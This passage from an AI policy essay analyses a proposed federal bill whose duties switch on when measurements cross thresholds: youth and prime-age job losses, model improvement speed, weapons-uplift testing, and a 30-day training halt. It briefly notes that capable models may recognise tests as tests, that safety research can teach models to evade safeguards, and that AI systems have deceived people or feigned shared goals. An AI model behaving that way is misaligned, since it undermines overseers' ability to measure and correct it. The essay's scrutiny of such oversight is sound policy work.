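A federal bill could combine several of these tools. From the start, large developers would send CAISI test results and incident reports every quarter, employees who reported dangers would be protected from retaliation, and CAISI would get its $84 million a year. The bill's other duties would apply only once a measurement triggered them.

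| Condition | Who measures it | What switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs has fallen 15% behind that in other jobs, for two quarters running | The Bureau of Labor Statistics, from payroll records | The government pays part of the wages of people in their first job |
| The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work is three points below its 2025 average for two quarters | The bureau | Longer unemployment benefits, and severance from employers that cut staff while their revenue holds up |
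| Testers can't rule out that a model would help a novice make a mass-casualty weapon | CAISI | No release until safeguards work, and strict security for the weights |
| A developer's models improve at least twice as fast as they did up to October 2025 | Inspectors sent by CAISI | Inspectors work on site with live, unredacted data |
| They improve four times as fast, or the developer refuses access | The same inspectors | The commerce secretary may halt training for 30 days, with court review within ten |

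The capability duties would switch off after a year below the threshold, and the whole law would expire after ten years. The job conditions don't mention AI as a cause, because nobody can reliably measure AI's role and employers have good reason to dispute it. Similarly, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes giving workers cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once disruption from AI passes defined thresholds.

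The first condition would probably be met on the day the law passed, because the gap in ADP's payroll records was already 19% in June 2026. National surveys show a smaller gap, so whether the government started paying wages might depend on which data the law used.

The speed condition is even more sensitive. METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is just below the threshold, but the top of its range is well above it. The bill could use the top of the range whenever a developer had withheld relevant data. METR says Anthropic did so in a small number of cases, so under this rule inspectors would go in.

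### If progress is slow

If AI progresses slowly, the standing duties would cost little, about $840 million over ten years for CAISI plus some paperwork. The speed conditions would switch off, inspectors would leave, and the law would expire without halting anything.

An ordinary recession would also trigger the condition on jobs. Between 2007 and late 2009, the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work fell by about five percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Longer benefits are a good response to any recession, but severance is not, because it discourages employers from hiring again. The bill therefore doesn't require severance from employers whose revenue has fallen.

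The weapons condition is a worse fit for this future. Current models pass most quick biology tests, so testers couldn't rule out the danger for a growing number of models, including cheap ones. Developers of open-weight models can't guarantee safeguards that any user can remove, so the bill would in effect ban their stronger models even if the danger never appeared. The bill could instead apply only when laboratory trials showed a danger, but that evidence would probably come too late for a model that really was dangerous, so legislators have to decide which error they prefer.

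### If AI displaces workers without superintelligence

Suppose the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs falls by two percentage points a year for four years, from 80% to 72%, and then stays there. The bill's benefits would start around the end of the second year, when about five million fewer people in that age group would have jobs. The call handlers whose employer replaced them in the first year would get nothing extra.

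If the bill compared each year with the average of the previous three instead of with 2025, as a drafter copying the 1970 unemployment law might do, the benefits would still start in the second year. But they would stop in the fifth, when about ten million people would still be without the jobs they would have had in 2025, because that year's 72% is only two points below the average of 76%, 74% and 72%.

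Paying those ten million people $2,000 a month would cost about $250 billion a year, while payroll tax revenue was falling. The bill provides no source for that money, which is its biggest failure in this future. A public stake in AI companies could supply some of it. Unemployment benefits depend on past earnings, so a graduate who never got a first job would receive none. The wage subsidy might help her, but only if an employer still wanted to hire a beginner at a discount.

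### If AI rapidly improves itself

The bill is weakest if AI progress becomes very fast, which is the future that worries its supporters most. Quarterly data that takes six weeks to analyze can be four and a half months out of date. If models improve at twice the old rate, they make nine months of ordinary progress in that time. At ten times the old rate, they make almost four years of it, so a developer could pass the four-times threshold and reach something far more dangerous before anyone had measured it.

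The bill puts inspectors with live data on site at the lower threshold because they would shorten the delay. They would still depend on tests that a capable model might recognize as tests, and on records that AI agents increasingly help to write. The halt order would not reach a foreign developer or stolen weights.

The 30-day limit is also risky, because if Congress deadlocks, training resumes whether or not the danger has passed. If the halt instead continued until Congress ended it, a president could use it to cripple a company he disliked and veto any attempt to lift it. A judge could stop the clearest abuses, but few judges could tell whether a model was about to become uncontrollable. No wording avoids both dangers, so legislators have to decide whether they are more worried about an uncontrollable model or about a president abusing the power to halt training.

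### Is optionality just delay?

Critics of optionality can point out that somebody always has a reason to wait for better information. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that a careful person in 2020 might have committed to a pause if AI seemed to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' goals. AI systems have since done both, or come close, and nobody paused. The paper proposes acting now as if those commitments had existed.

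Early conditions can also be wrong. Watney recalls that two or three years ago AI safety researchers broadly agreed that models should learn from published safety research during training. Many now think the opposite, because the same material can teach a model to evade safeguards. If legislators had written the first view into law, developers might now have to train their models in a way that makes them less safe.

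Brundage's complaint is more damaging. He wrote in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, and now says policy is in triage. The problems he attributes to the lost year mostly concern capacity. Governments cut public health programs, started late on defending critical systems against AI-run attacks, and created little demand for auditors. There are now too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies, so he would focus on the top few dozen at most, and on a narrow set of risks.

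Winter and Bullock can agree with nearly all of this, since their fourth assumption is that capacity takes years to build. That assumption also weakens any use of their argument to justify doing nothing, because each year without staff or reporting leaves the next legislature with fewer choices. Brundage differs from them mainly in wanting rules that require a safety policy to be good. A bill with money, a start date and conditions for stronger duties makes real use of optionality, while one that sets up a study and promises to revisit the subject only delays action.

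### Capacity that nobody uses

A government could build all this and still fail to act. Anthropic hoped that once its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to respond, but it reports that federal action did not follow. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people who disagree about almost everything else support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet in May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action. Watney blames inertia and low political interest for the underfunding of CAISI.

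Automatic triggers are meant to solve this by taking effect without a new vote, but legislators can still vote to stop them. A 1997 law required automatic cuts to doctors' Medicare fees when spending on their services grew faster than a target. Congress passed 17 temporary measures between 2003 and 2014 to prevent the cuts, and it abolished the formula in 2015. A trigger that halted a leading AI company's training would meet at least as much resistance. The jobs triggers would probably last longer because they pay voters.

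Watney recommends having vetted proposals ready for the next policy window. The United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, and passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks. He warns that without drafts, lawmakers in such a moment will pass whatever is available. He also wants support from both parties, so that the next administration doesn't dismantle the institutions it inherits.
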